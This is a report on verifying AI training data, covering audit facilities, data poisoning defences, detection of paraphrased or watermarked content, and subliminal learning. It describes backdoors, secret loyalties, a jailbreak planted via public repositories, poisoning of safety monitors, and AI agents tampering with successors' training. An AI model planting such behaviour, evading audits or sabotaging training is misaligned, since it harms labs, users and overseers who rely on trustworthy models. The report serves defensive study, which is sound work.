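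*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes a separate site where the auditor supplies and operates the computers and the lab controls the space around them. The lab can block radio signals, monitor every cable, and search the operators as they leave. The auditor can trust the answer because it comes from its own machines, while the lab can rely on its own security to keep information from leaving the site. The remaining risks, such as a bribed guard, are ones that labs already face in their own data centres.

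Cankaya's version keeps the data at Tarn's site. Three clusters, built from different chips and software, receive the same data and run the same checks. If all three produce the same result, it goes to both sides. The clusters need a lot of computing power, which usually means complex chips that nobody can fully verify. Each party therefore uses a small, simple computer to supervise a fast but untrusted one. The small computer sends the fast one the inputs of a calculation but not the answer Tarn claimed, so a corrupted fast machine cannot fake a match.

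A corrupted cluster could still block a result by disagreeing on purpose. The auditor's cluster could also leak information this way, signalling one bit to the auditor each time it chose whether to disagree. The two sides therefore need to agree in advance on how many faults they will tolerate. Cankaya warns that even a few leaked bits could matter, because the clusters handle weights and training data. But the facility might need only three racks of computers, which are much easier to guard than a whole data centre.

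The treaty also needs rules for when a check goes wrong. If Tarn cannot produce data that match the hash, it has failed the check. If the data match but the re-run gives a different result, Tarn may have lied about the computation, or a cosmic ray may have flipped a bit. Treating every mismatch as cheating would soon destroy the treaty, but accepting every excuse would remove the deterrent. Cankaya calls for tests to find out which faults occur naturally and a procedure that clearly establishes error or malice, but does not specify the details.

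Arms control provides a limited precedent. Researchers have built devices that measure a nuclear warhead's radiation and show inspectors only whether the warhead passes. According to Cankaya, three decades of work on electronics that both sides could trust for this purpose have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. An AI audit requires far more computing, so Cankaya advises against trying to build a shared trusted processor.

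### Deciding what to check

Even a perfectly secure facility will give the wrong answer if it runs the wrong test. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes a lab that hides a finished set of weights in its "training data" and submits code that simply copies them into the model. A re-run would reproduce the result exactly, although no training took place. To prevent this, the auditor could require the code to have the standard form of training:

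*W*ᵢ₊₁ = *W*ᵢ + *u*(*g*₁, …, *g*ᵢ)

Here *W*ᵢ is the set of weights at step *i*. The gradient *g*ᵢ measures how the loss on that step's batch would change if each weight changed slightly, and *u* is a short rule for turning gradients into an adjustment. The auditor can calculate the gradients with its own program, which leaves Tarn much less room to hide a trick and lets the auditor concentrate on the code that computes the loss.

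The auditor also has to judge whether the data are what Tarn says they are. It could trace randomly chosen documents to a public collection, ask suppliers to confirm that they provided them, or rerun the program that generated any artificial text. None of these checks is conclusive, since a supplier might lie and someone could have planted material in the public collection.

Some questions need human judgement, such as whether a chemistry document would help someone make a weapon. Harack and colleagues describe assessors who work inside the neutral facility and report one bit per judgement. An assessor may notice what an automated test misses. But Tarn would worry about what the assessor remembers, since a person's memory can't be wiped like a computer's. An assessor also can't read all of a ten-trillion-token dataset, and would depend on software to choose the documents.

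### The objection that exact repetition is impractical

To re-run a computation exactly, the facility has to reproduce everything that affected the result, including the chips, the compiled code and the way the work was divided among machines. Ordinary networking software doesn't even split the same file into the same packets each time. Much of the traffic, such as staff logging in to fix a server, has nothing to do with a model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cites one expert's estimate that emulating an AI chip in software costs about 10,000 times as much as using the chip, which would make it practical only on a very small scale.

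Cankaya replies that the lab doesn't need to record every detail. For a model answering customers, it has to note five things:

- the type of chip
- the exact weights
- how the work was divided among chips
- the software versions
- how many requests the chip processed together

Only the last, a single number, changes from moment to moment. With this information, Cankaya reproduced the rounding of a 4-billion-parameter model in software, without the original type of chip. The lab can store the original packets instead of recreating them.

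Sampling also makes a slow re-run practical. If emulation takes 10,000 times as much computation as the original run but the auditor checks only one request in a million, the total computation rises by 1%. The number of checks needed does not depend on the size of the data centre. If 3,000 random checks all pass, the auditor can be 95% confident that no more than 0.1% of the work was false.

These replies are fairly convincing for models that serve customers, at least for the traffic the model produces, but they help less with training. If 0.1% of a ten-trillion-token run were false, the false portion would be ten billion tokens, or about 77,000 novels. Donaghy and colleagues showed that training can be repeated exactly, but the lab has to plan for this before the run starts. If it doesn't, the facility can still search the data that came through the gateway, but it can't confirm exactly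 how Tarn used it.

### The private auditor

Most labs will deal with an auditor from their own country long before a treaty inspector. Harack and colleagues suggest that a national regulator could build a similar facility and let industry and civil society groups verify it. The regulator could then show companies that it cannot expose their secrets. A lab could more simply hire a private auditor, but it would have to trust the auditor's discretion, and the public would have to trust the auditor's independence.

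*Frontier AI Auditing*, a report from January 2026, bases such audits on deep and secure access to the company's unpublished information. Its four AI Assurance Levels range from an audit of a system over a limited period to continuous verification designed to withstand deception. An auditor who visits Tarn for three weeks might settle a content claim about the files Tarn shows them, but an exclusivity claim needs something much closer to continuous verification.

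Payment can weaken an audit at any level. If Tarn chooses and pays its auditor and can hire another next year, the auditor has a reason to avoid findings that Tarn would dislike. A regulator could assign auditors and pay them from a fee charged to all labs, but Tarn would then have less say over who sees its data. Job offers create a similar conflict. Harack and colleagues suggest that assessors who have seen sensitive material might be barred for some years from working for any government or major AI company. They propose this mainly to protect secrets, but it would also stop assessors from being lenient towards a future employer.

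The White House said on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month and to set up internal safety teams, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The accord is voluntary, and minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies may have to choose their auditors before they know those standards. For a publisher, the terms of access will matter more than the appointment, because an auditor who can read Tarn's policies but not search its training data cannot tell whether the novels are there.

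## When the lab is the victim of insiders or poisoned data

Tarn may want an audit even if no publisher or government asks for one. An employee, a hacker or a stranger with a website could slip material into Tarn's training data that gives the model a hidden behaviour, such as a backdoor or a secret loyalty to a particular person, company or state. In this threat model the lab is honest and wants to know the truth about its own data.

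### Who might plant the data

To poison a lab's training data, an outsider only has to publish something that the lab's crawler will collect. In 2025, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator did this to DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model. Text that Pliny had placed in public code repositories ended up in the training data and gave users a way around the model's safety guardrails, according to Banerjee and Aarne's *AI Integrity* (2026), a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy.

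Some outsiders want to make models worse. Poison Fountain, a project started by people who work in AI, asks website owners to link to pages of false or harmful material, as Red Hot Cyber reported in *Poisoning AI Data* (2026). TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes the specialised systems used by hospitals and banks as more attractive targets, because they often learn from narrower datasets with fewer checks.

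Insiders are more likely to succeed in poisoning training data than outsiders, who can't be sure that their text will pass the lab's filters or reach a training run at all. An attacker usually needs inside access to alter the data for the later stages of training, in which a lab teaches the model to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests, because those data are mostly private. Banerjee and Aarne add that an insider can study the lab's filters and write material that passes them, and that labs probably vet these private data less strictly than web pages.

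They consider states the most likely attackers, since a state has money and skilled hackers and can recruit a lab's staff. Executives also worry them, because a senior leader can often override security controls and explain away unusual access. They also include AI agents, which labs use for coding and research, because an agent with goals of its own could tamper with the training of its successor.

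Access inside a lab can be very broad. In The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, people familiar with the company say that anyone who could read OpenAI's code could also see the details of many projects. In October 2026, prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The charge concerns eavesdropping, not training data, and Ifeng reported in November that the engineer pleaded not guilty. OpenAI says it invests heavily in protection against insiders.

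### How few documents it takes

The earlier figure of 250 documents for planting a backdoor comes from an experiment that Souly and colleagues published in October 2025. It was then the largest experiment on poisoning during pre-training, the first and longest stage of training. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. The documents were meant to make a model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every size, although the largest model had learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

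The same pattern held in fine-tuning, where insiders are most likely to attack. When Souly and colleagues varied the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the number of poisoned examples still largely determined whether the attack worked.

Producing gibberish is a fairly harmless behaviour, and Anthropic, which took part in the research, cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors would survive later stages of training, and newer studies disagree about how model size affects survival. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) measured how planted discussion posts changed which of two named entities a model preferred. After fine-tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept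 less than 15%. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that a hidden behaviour planted only during pre-training could survive clean later training, more often in larger models but far less often when the poison was rare.

These models were all much smaller than the leading commercial ones. Until someone tests larger models, a cautious lab should plan for a few hundred hostile documents, however big its dataset is.

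### What a tamper-proof record stops

The research organisation Forethought recommends that labs track all their training data in a way that nobody can secretly alter. Its rough research note, *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), focuses mainly on AI systems that can do AI research as well as human experts. A secretly loyal system of this kind could pass its loyalty on to the models it helps to build, until every model the company makes shares it. A tracking system takes time to build, so labs may have to start well before AI systems become this capable.

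Banerjee and Aarne describe what such a system would contain:

- storage that a lab can write to once and never change, with copies in several places and regular re-hashing to detect alterations
- approval by more than one person for any change to a dataset
- the address and time of collection for every web page, and the name of the model that wrote any AI-generated text
- a log of every filter and other transformation applied to the data
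- signed hashes of the weights at each stage, and regular checks that the model serving customers is the approved one

Suppose an employee copies 250 poisoned documents into the folder that feeds Tarn's training cluster. If the training program accepts only files whose hashes are in the record, it will reject them. Adding them to the record would require a colleague's approval, and the record would keep both names beside the files. The employee might instead train a poisoned copy of the model elsewhere and put it on Tarn's servers. Detecting that swap would require checking the weights on the servers against the signed hash of the approved weights, because the data record would not reveal it.

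The main drawbacks are storage and delay. Banerjee and Aarne consider saving the weights, random seeds and batch at every training step, but expect storage to become a major bottleneck. They also call for more research into exactly repeatable training, like that of Donaghy and colleagues. Extra approvals also slow engineers down. A former OpenAI researcher quoted by The Indian Express wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

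### What it leaves to the filters

A record of where a document came from doesn't show how the document will affect the model. If Tarn's crawler collects a poisoned web page in the normal way, the page enters the record with the correct address, time and hash. Tarn then depends on its filters to detect and remove the harmful page.

If a filter catches 99.9% of poisoned documents, an attacker who publishes 250,000 will still get about 250 through, which may be enough to poison the model. In a similar calculation for a hypothetical model trained on 100 trillion tokens, Banerjee and Aarne conclude that the attacker would have to supply only about 0.0003% of the dataset. The lab cannot simply make the filter stricter, because a filter that wrongly removed 1% of harmless text would discard a trillion of this model's training tokens.

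Lamerton and Roger found in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) that an AI monitor could pick out planted data. As the planted data were diluted from 12.5% to 3.125% of the total, the share of the monitor's most serious warnings that were correct fell from 71% to 33%. Those percentages come from only seven and three warnings, so the drop could be due to chance. A real attack could also dilute the planted data far more, since 3.125% is roughly 20,000 times the share of poisoned data in the training set of Souly and colleagues' largest model.

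Inspecting a sample would not be enough to clean the data. If Tarn's ten million documents include 250 poisoned ones, a random 1% sample will contain two or three of them on average. If a reader recognised them, Tarn would know that someone had attacked it, but nearly all the poisoned documents would still be in the dataset. Tarn could then use the record to look up where the recognised documents came from and remove everything else from the same source.

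Filters may work better against more ambitious attacks. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* argues that a loyal model has to learn who its master is, what that master wants and when it is safe to act, and that teaching it this would probably take more planted data than linking a phrase to a fixed response. A filter would then have more chances to catch some of that data. Nobody has established how much more data is needed, and data that looks harmless can sometimes pass a filter and still give the model a trait.

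Anthropic considers poisoning somewhat easier to defend against than to carry out, because the attacker must choose the documents before the lab inspects them. The lab loses this advantage if the attacker can practise on its filters first. Forethought therefore suggests restricting information about the filters within the company. Banerjee and Aarne would divide the work among separate teams, require joint approval for changes, and plant known bad samples to test whether the filters still work. They acknowledge that this secrecy could make the filters worse and would give a lot of power to the few people who understand the whole system.

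An insider might also attack the monitor. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* cites research in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to put a backdoor in a safety filter. A lab may therefore need at least one monitoring tool from an independent source.

### Forethought's three plans

Forethought sorts the possible defences into three plans according to how good the lab's security is.

| | Tracks all training data | Prevents model swaps | Audits the trained model |
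|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Plan B | No | Yes | Yes |
| Plan C | No | No | Yes |

In January 2026, Forethought suspected that the leading labs were at Plan C. An attacker targeting such a lab would probably find it easier to train a disloyal model separately and swap it for the real one after the audit than to poison the training data. Better auditing methods would not help, because nobody would audit the replacement.

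Under Plan B, the attacker has to influence the real training run, and the altered model has to pass the audit. The auditor has to find the hidden behaviour without a reliable list of the model's training data. Lamerton and Roger's experiments suggest that this is hard. They tried five standard ways of questioning their secretly loyal models, and none exposed the loyalty unless the auditor already knew which politician the model favoured. Even then, the highest success rate was 17%. They expect methods that examine a model's internals to do better, but did not test any.

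Plan A adds the tamper-proof record. The lab can filter the training data before training and keep that data to guide the audit afterwards, so an attacker has to get poisoned data past both the filter and the audit. Forethought expects Plan B to prove inadequate eventually and sees it as a stopgap while labs build Plan A.

Forethought would nevertheless devote about 55% of research effort to Plan B, 40% to Plan A and 5% to Plan C. It thinks labs will more likely than not have reached Plan A by the time poisoning could cause a catastrophe, partly because AI could speed up the engineering. But if very powerful AI arrives within a few years, labs will probably have only Plan B, so the research for that case needs to start now.

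For both plans, Forethought proposes contests in which one team tries to poison a model and another tries to detect it. The organisers hold the defence fixed and give the attackers more power, for example by letting them practise against the filters, until the attackers win. The defenders then try to improve their methods. If they still can't win reliably, the contest moves on to extra security measures. This would help labs see which measures are worth paying for.

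### The same record, seen from inside and outside

A lab that fears poisoning and an auditor who distrusts the lab might both ask for a complete record of the training data, but they need different things from it.

| | The lab is the suspect | The lab is the victim |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | The lab's management | An employee, a hacker, an outside publisher or an AI agent |
| Undeclared data | Data that the lab hid from the auditor | Data that someone hid from the lab |
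| Who holds the logs | The auditor, or a system the lab cannot alter | The lab, in a system that no one employee can alter |
| Who may see the data | As few outsiders as possible | The lab's security staff and anyone they choose |
| Who must not know the tests | The lab | Most of the lab's own staff |
| Success | The auditor rejects any false claim | No hidden behaviour reaches the released model |
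| A hash that does not match | Possible evidence of cheating | A reason to investigate |

An outside auditor has the most trouble establishing the exclusivity claim, but an honest lab such as Tarn knows which computers it used and can check all of them. The content claim is harder for the lab because it does not know what a poisoned document looks like, whereas a publisher can search for the words of its own novels.

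The honest lab also avoids many of the difficulties described in earlier sections. Because it is checking its own data, it can open every file and re-run any step without a zero-knowledge proof, a secure enclave or a neutral facility.

Tarn trusts the record because an employee acting alone would struggle to falsify it. But Tarn's managers could leave out a second training run on rented machines, order two people to approve a false entry, or even replace the whole record with a backdated one. Every hash in the new record would match its file, but the publisher would learn only what Tarn chose to include.

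Tarn can close part of this gap by publishing hashes of its datasets before training starts. *Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026) recommends doing this in an append-only log, where anyone can add entries but nobody can delete them. Tarn could not then rewrite its account after a lawsuit began. But the account could have been false from the start, as with any commitment, so the publisher would still need evidence that Tarn does not control, such as an independent re-run or a signed record of training steps that Tarn cannot forge.

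A disloyal chief executive fits partly into both threat models, because the company is the victim but the attacker may control the record as completely as a dishonest lab would. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* therefore recommends continual checks on everyone's access to the training system, including executives'. Tarn could go further and give an outside firm one of the keys needed to approve changes to the dataset. Tarn's executives could then not approve a false entry by themselves, and outsiders would have more reason to believe the record.

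Outsiders can also test a lab's defences by attacking them. Banerjee and Aarne want the US government to organise exercises in which teams from the intelligence agencies try to break into labs' systems and private security firms try to poison leading models. If Tarn did well, its customers could have more confidence that an intruder had not altered the model. The publisher would learn very little from the exercise, because Tarn already controls the systems it would use to train on the novels.

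## Content that was paraphrased, translated or regenerated before training

Suppose Tarn has an AI model rewrite the publisher's thirty novels sentence by sentence and then trains only on the rewritten text. Tarn commits to the rewritten files, proves every training step in zero knowledge, and lets the publisher search the files in an enclave. All the proofs are valid, and the search finds none of the publisher's sentences. Even so, the trained model has learned the plots, the characters and probably some of the style of the novels.

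A proof of use or exclusivity establishes which bytes a lab trained on, but not whose work they came from or what knowledge they contain, because the same content can take many forms. A court might have to decide whether a rewritten novel still counts as a copy. The question is easier for a weapons inspector, since translated instructions for making a pathogen are as dangerous as the original.

Rewritten content can also keep much of its training value. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Olmo 3, an open model, on half the questions in a reasoning test. Its accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points whether it saw exact copies or reworded versions. On a programming test, exact copies improved results on the copied problems by 17 points, compared with 9 for reworded versions.

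Labs transform data for ordinary reasons, so an auditor can't treat every transformed document as a sign of cheating. For example, *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) presents a trillion-token training collection translated across 36 languages, and OpenAI used three older models to generate data for GPT-6 Astra.

### Matching the wording

Auditors can choose between stricter and more tolerant ways of looking for a text.

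| Method | Changes it survives | Likely false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Exact hash | None | Practically none |
| Shared word sequences | Cuts, and edits that leave some passages intact | Quotations and stock phrases |
| Near-duplicate search | Small edits throughout a document | Standard forms and templates |
| Comparison of meaning | Paraphrase and often translation | Independent works on the same subject |
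| Tests on the finished model | Varies by test | Text that is easy to predict or comes from a similar source |

An exact hash can identify a known file, such as a pirated e-book, but converting the file to another format prevents a match.

A search for shared word sequences can still find a text after some of its wording has changed. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), the developers of a family of open models used one to keep test questions out of their training data. They hashed every run of eight tokens in the questions and looked for the same runs in the data. They chose eight instead of the default five so that a match would need a longer overlap. No more than 0.026% of the documents in any dataset matched. The fingerprints in Training Witnesses support a similar search.

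Light editing rarely defeats a search for matching eight-word runs. If an editor replaces one word in three at random, each run survives with probability (2/3)⁸, or about 4%, so a 1,000-word passage would still contain about 39 intact runs. A thorough paraphrase also changes the order of the words and may leave none.

Near-duplicate search compares whole documents. Let *A* and *B* be the sets of three-word sequences in two texts. Their Jaccard overlap is the number of sequences they share divided by the number of different sequences in both texts together:

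J = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

Take these two sentences, ignoring capitals and punctuation:

- The old captain closed the cabin door before the storm arrived.
- Before the storm arrived, the old captain shut the cabin door.

Each has 11 words and therefore nine three-word sequences.

| Only in the first | In both | Only in the second |
|---|---|---|
| old captain closed | the old captain | storm arrived the |
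| captain closed the | the cabin door | arrived the old |
| closed the cabin | before the storm | old captain shut |
| cabin door before | the storm arrived | captain shut the |
| door before the | | shut the cabin |

A human reader would see at once that the sentences mean the same thing, but their overlap is only 4/14, or about 0.29. Near-duplicate filters often require an overlap of 0.8, so they would treat the sentences as unrelated. A search for shared eight-word sequences would also miss the connection, because the longest run the sentences share is four words. Their SHA-256 hashes would be no more alike than those of any two different files.

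Changing "closed" to "opened" in the first sentence reverses its meaning, but the new sentence shares six of 12 sequences with the original, an overlap of 0.5. By this measure, it is closer to the original than the paraphrase is. The sentence "The skipper sealed his quarters ahead of the gale" has an overlap of zero.

Comparing every pair of documents in a large dataset would take too long, so programs estimate the overlap with MinHash. They hash all the sequences in a document and keep the smallest value. The chance that two documents have the same smallest value equals their Jaccard overlap, so repeating this with a few hundred hash functions gives a good estimate. The method can miss a copied page inside a long document, because the rest of the document lowers the overlap.

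Yang and colleagues found in 2023 that such filters missed rephrased test questions. Spiesberger and colleagues have since measured this weakness on real training data. They took programming problems from two tests, found training documents that posed or solved the same problems in other words, and ran the standard filters on each pair of problem and document.

| Filter | Share removed, CodeForces | Share removed, MBPP |
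|---|---|---|
| Shared run of 13 tokens | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Shared run of 50 characters | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| Near-duplicate search at 0.8, with a 13-token check | 0.09% | 0.00% |
| All the filters they tried | 10.87% | 0.57% |

### Comparing the meaning

To find those pairs, Spiesberger and colleagues used embeddings. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of similarity between two lists **a** and **b** is the cosine of the angle between them:

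similarity = (**a** · **b**) / (‖**a**‖ × ‖**b**‖)

For each test problem, researchers shortlisted the training documents with the highest similarity scores (the maximum is 1) and had a language model judge whether each one matched the problem. They found at least one match for every MBPP problem and 76% of CodeForces problems.

Similarity alone would have produced many false alarms, since even among pairs that scored above 0.8, only 60–85% were true matches. The language model did better but still made mistakes. On 190 pairs that Spiesberger and colleagues labelled by hand, it recognised at least 96% of the equivalent ones. It missed 30% of the CodeForces pairs in which one text covered only part of the other, and it wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of the pairs that did not match.

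For the publisher, an auditor might shortlist 100 documents for each of the thirty novels. At an error rate of 5.5%, up to 165 of the 3,000 pairs would be false matches, and somebody would have to read them. The real rate could be higher, because it is easier to tell whether two programming problems are the same than whether two thrillers are. A match in meaning also does not show that one text came from the other, since two novelists can independently write about a captain who shuts a cabin door before a storm.

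The computation is manageable for a large lab. Embedding 260 gigabytes took two days on eight GPUs. At that speed, a dataset of ten trillion tokens, or about 40 terabytes, would take 1,000 GPUs about two and a half days.

Translation removes nearly all shared word sequences, but an embedding model trained on both languages can often match the texts. Summaries are harder to match, because one paragraph may summarize a whole book and also resemble many other books. If someone encoded the text so that it no longer reads as language, the auditor can't compare its meaning without decoding it.

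### Looking for traces in the finished model

If a search of the data finds nothing, the auditor can try membership inference on the model, typically by looking for texts that the model predicts unusually well. Researchers often score such tests by AUC, the chance that the test ranks a random training document above a random document from outside the training data, which is 0.5 for guessing.

In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated a 50-billion-token stage in the training of OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They matched 7,814 pairs of documents by subject area and difficulty, then inserted one randomly chosen document from each pair into the training data. The institute's own model had trained on the same data without the insertions, so it was an almost ideal comparison.

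For new documents that the model saw once, this comparison gave an AUC of 0.767, but at a 1% false alarm rate it caught only 3.8% of the training documents. Later refinements, including a separate threshold for each type of text, raised this to 31.4%. A real outsider would not have such a good comparison model.

The reliability of a positive result depends on how many of the tested documents were in the training data. Suppose a test detects 3.8% of training documents and wrongly flags 1% of the others. If half the tested documents were in the training data, a positive result is right 79% of the time. If only one in 100 was, it is right less than 4% of the time.

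Tests on collections are much stronger. Banaei and colleagues needed only 13 matched pairs for an 80% chance of detection at a 5% false-alarm rate. They needed 14 when they used a comparison model that an outsider could train from the published recipe, and 87 when they used an earlier published version of the model. A publisher with many books therefore has better odds than the author of one. But the publisher needs similar texts that the lab definitely did not use, and a leading lab's recipe is usually secret.

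Without a comparison model, the results are weaker. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tried 18 tests on open models, and the best average AUC was 0.68. Some scores moved by as much as 0.42 when the training documents differed in style or date from the documents not used in training, so a test can look successful because it has detected a difference in dates. In *WildTrace*, Zhang, Liu and Wei (2026) used 2.5 million realistic examples to study the later stages of training, and their best method averaged 0.529, barely better than guessing. Shi and colleagues also point out that most of these methods respond to exact wording. Paraphrasing should therefore weaken them further.

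### A test designed for disguised data

*Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, August 2026) directly addresses paraphrased data. It describes a game between a data owner, who acts as the auditor, and a trainer who may lie.

The trainer has a secret bit *b*. If *b* = 1, the trainer fine-tuned the model on data derived from the owner's, possibly after disguising them. If *b* = 0, the data came from an independent source. The auditor can only ask the model questions and read its answers, and must then guess *b*. With *b*′ as the guess, the measure of success is:

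advantage = | Pr[*b*′ = 1 | *b* = 1] − Pr[*b*′ = 1 | *b* = 0] |

An auditor who guesses at random has an advantage of 0, and one who is always right has an advantage of 1.

The study covers three ways in which a trainer might obscure the source:

- using part of the owner's data, while the auditor holds only a different part
- paraphrasing the data before training
- fine-tuning a "teacher" model on the owner's data, then training the released model to imitate the teacher on data from elsewhere

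An ordinary membership test gave the wrong answer when the owner's data had been paraphrased before training. The data were conversations between patients and doctors, and the trainer falsely claimed to have used conversations written by ChatGPT instead. A lower score was supposed to indicate training data, but the owner's conversations scored 0.411 and ChatGPT's scored 0.115, so the result would have wrongly supported the trainer's claim.

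Huang and colleagues instead compare the model's general habits with those of the owner's collection. The method starts with nearly empty prompts, because questions about medicine would make any model sound like a doctor. It then turns the answers into new prompts until it has about 2,000 samples, and calculates:

score = *m* / *e*^(*k*γ)

*m* measures how similar the samples and the owner's data are in meaning, γ measures how differently they use distinctive words, and *k* sets the weight of that difference. A high score requires similarity in both meaning and the use of distinctive words. For one model trained on paraphrased conversations, the owner's original data scored 0.718 / 1.077 = 0.67, while ChatGPT's conversations scored 0.469 / 1.050 = 0.45. The threshold was 0.5, and the auditor also had to be 95% confident that the score exceeded it.

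Across medical and legal data and three models with 2.8 to 8 billion parameters, the method detected 95.62% of guilty cases and wrongly accused 4.38% of innocent ones, an advantage of about 0.91. These figures are averages over a range of thresholds where the results were stable. Huang and colleagues chose that range using the same datasets, so error rates on new data could be higher. If one in 20 suspected trainers were guilty, only 53% of accusations would be correct at these rates.

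The method works less well when the owner's data are a small part of the mixture, or when two sources are too alike to tell apart. In the main tests, the owner's data made up the whole fine-tuning set. Tarn's thirty novels contain about 3.9 million tokens, which is 0.04% of the dataset if the dataset's ten million documents average 1,000 tokens each. Similar thrillers from a rival publisher might match the model just as well.

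The test also creates a risk for the lab, because the same sampling can reveal private training data. In one experiment, it recovered more than 20% of the personal details.

### Marks placed before publication

An owner can add a hidden statistical mark to a text before publishing it. In *Watermarking for Proprietary Dataset Protection*, Kirchenbauer, Bartoldson and colleagues (2026) assume that an owner, Alice, suspects that a developer, Bob, will train on her documents. She has a language model paraphrase them using a secret key, which slightly biases the model towards certain words. If Bob trains on enough of the paraphrased text, his model learns the same bias.

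To test Bob's model, Alice scores it with her own key and many random ones. If her key ranks *r*th among *M* keys, the chance of doing at least that well by luck is:

*p* = *r* / *M*

If her key ranks first out of 1,000, for example, *p* is 0.001. She can therefore state a false-alarm rate in court, which she could not do with most membership tests.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested the method on a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 1,500 invented documents. The test separated the cases perfectly when marked text made up several per cent of the training tokens and the model trained on it repeatedly, but results were close to chance when each key covered only a small part of the data and the model trained on it once. The test also needs the model's probabilities for each next token, which commercial services may not provide.

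Other versions need less access or survive more training. Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang (2026), in *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection*, make small edits so that randomly chosen pairs of words appear together more often. They can detect the mark from a model's answers alone, even when the marked data are less than 5% of the fine-tuning tokens. *Leave No TRACE* (2025) reports that a mark remained clearly detectable after further training on 2.94 million unmarked samples, although the *p*-value rose from about 10⁻⁹⁴ to 10⁻³⁶.

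A watermark can't protect a book that is already in circulation. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) adds the watermark by having a model reword the text, with instructions to preserve its meaning and style, but a novelist may still refuse to have her prose reworded. Because the mark lies in the choice of words, a lab that paraphrases the text again may remove it.

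### Traits that pass through unrelated data

The dataset searches described so far all assume that whatever the model learns is somewhere in the text, if only in its meaning. Cloud and colleagues found an exception in 2025, which they called subliminal learning. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) summarises the main experiment. Cloud and colleagues told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. They removed any output that mentioned the trait and fine-tuned a student model on the rest. The student then named owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before.

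Harmful behaviour passed between models in the same way. A student model became misaligned after training on numbers generated by a misaligned teacher model, even though Cloud and colleagues had removed numbers with bad associations.

Gisler and colleagues found that paraphrases can also pass a teacher model's traits to its students. Their teacher, a small OpenAI model, rewrote sentences about subjects such as microscopes, and a second model rejected any paraphrase that strayed from the original meaning. Students of a teacher that preferred dolphins still chose dolphins 19 points more often than students of a neutral one. The effect was almost as large, at 18 points, when every sentence criticised dolphins. The effect was weak for elephants and wolves and not statistically significant for owls.

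*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. Instructing the teacher model to love cats acts much like adding one fixed list of numbers, a steering vector, to its internal calculations. The vector makes the teacher more likely to mention cats, but it also slightly changes which numbers the teacher picks when it continues a sequence. A student model that learns to copy those picks acquires a similar vector, and so also comes to prefer cats. When Blank and colleagues removed the vector from the teacher while it generated the data, almost no preference passed to the student.

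This explanation suggests that the student has to resemble the teacher, because a different model would represent cats differently. Cloud and colleagues found transfer only between models with the same starting point. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) later found weaker transfer between different models. They counted the students that named the teacher's animal more often than any student in a control group did.

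| What teacher and student had in common | Students that beat every control | Median gain among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different model families | 14% | 2.5 points |

The effect can also depend on the test instructions and the training method. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained students on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves. The students mentioned wolves in up to 98% of answers when the test used the same opening instructions as the training, but in no more than about 13% without them. The effect disappeared when they adjusted all the model's weights instead of training a small set of added ones. Tang and colleagues did find the effect when training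 all the weights, though in a much smaller model.

An audit can describe every document correctly and still miss a trait that a model could learn from the dataset. An inspector who reads a million number sequences will find nothing about owls, because none of the sequences mentions them. The signal lies in slight statistical biases across many sequences, and its effect depends on which model trains on them.

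Some of the signal may be detectable from how often each number appears. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies, 40–92% of the effect remained in one family of models, but only 5–36% in another. An auditor could compare these frequencies with a neutral model's, but would need to know what neutral data look like. According to *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), several earlier methods also require the auditor to know which trait to look for.

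Inspecting the trained model may work better. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) compared the student's weights with those of the original model and could identify the trait in nearly every student. They also used a student trained only on numbers to guide an image generator, which then drew the teacher's favourite animal more often. The student mainly picked up the subject, since a teacher that hated cats also led to more pictures of cats.

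Most of the subliminal learning experiments concern simple preferences. None shows that one model can pass a novel's plot to another through a list of numbers, so subliminal learning matters more to someone worried about hidden behaviour than to a publisher.

### Recording how derived data were made

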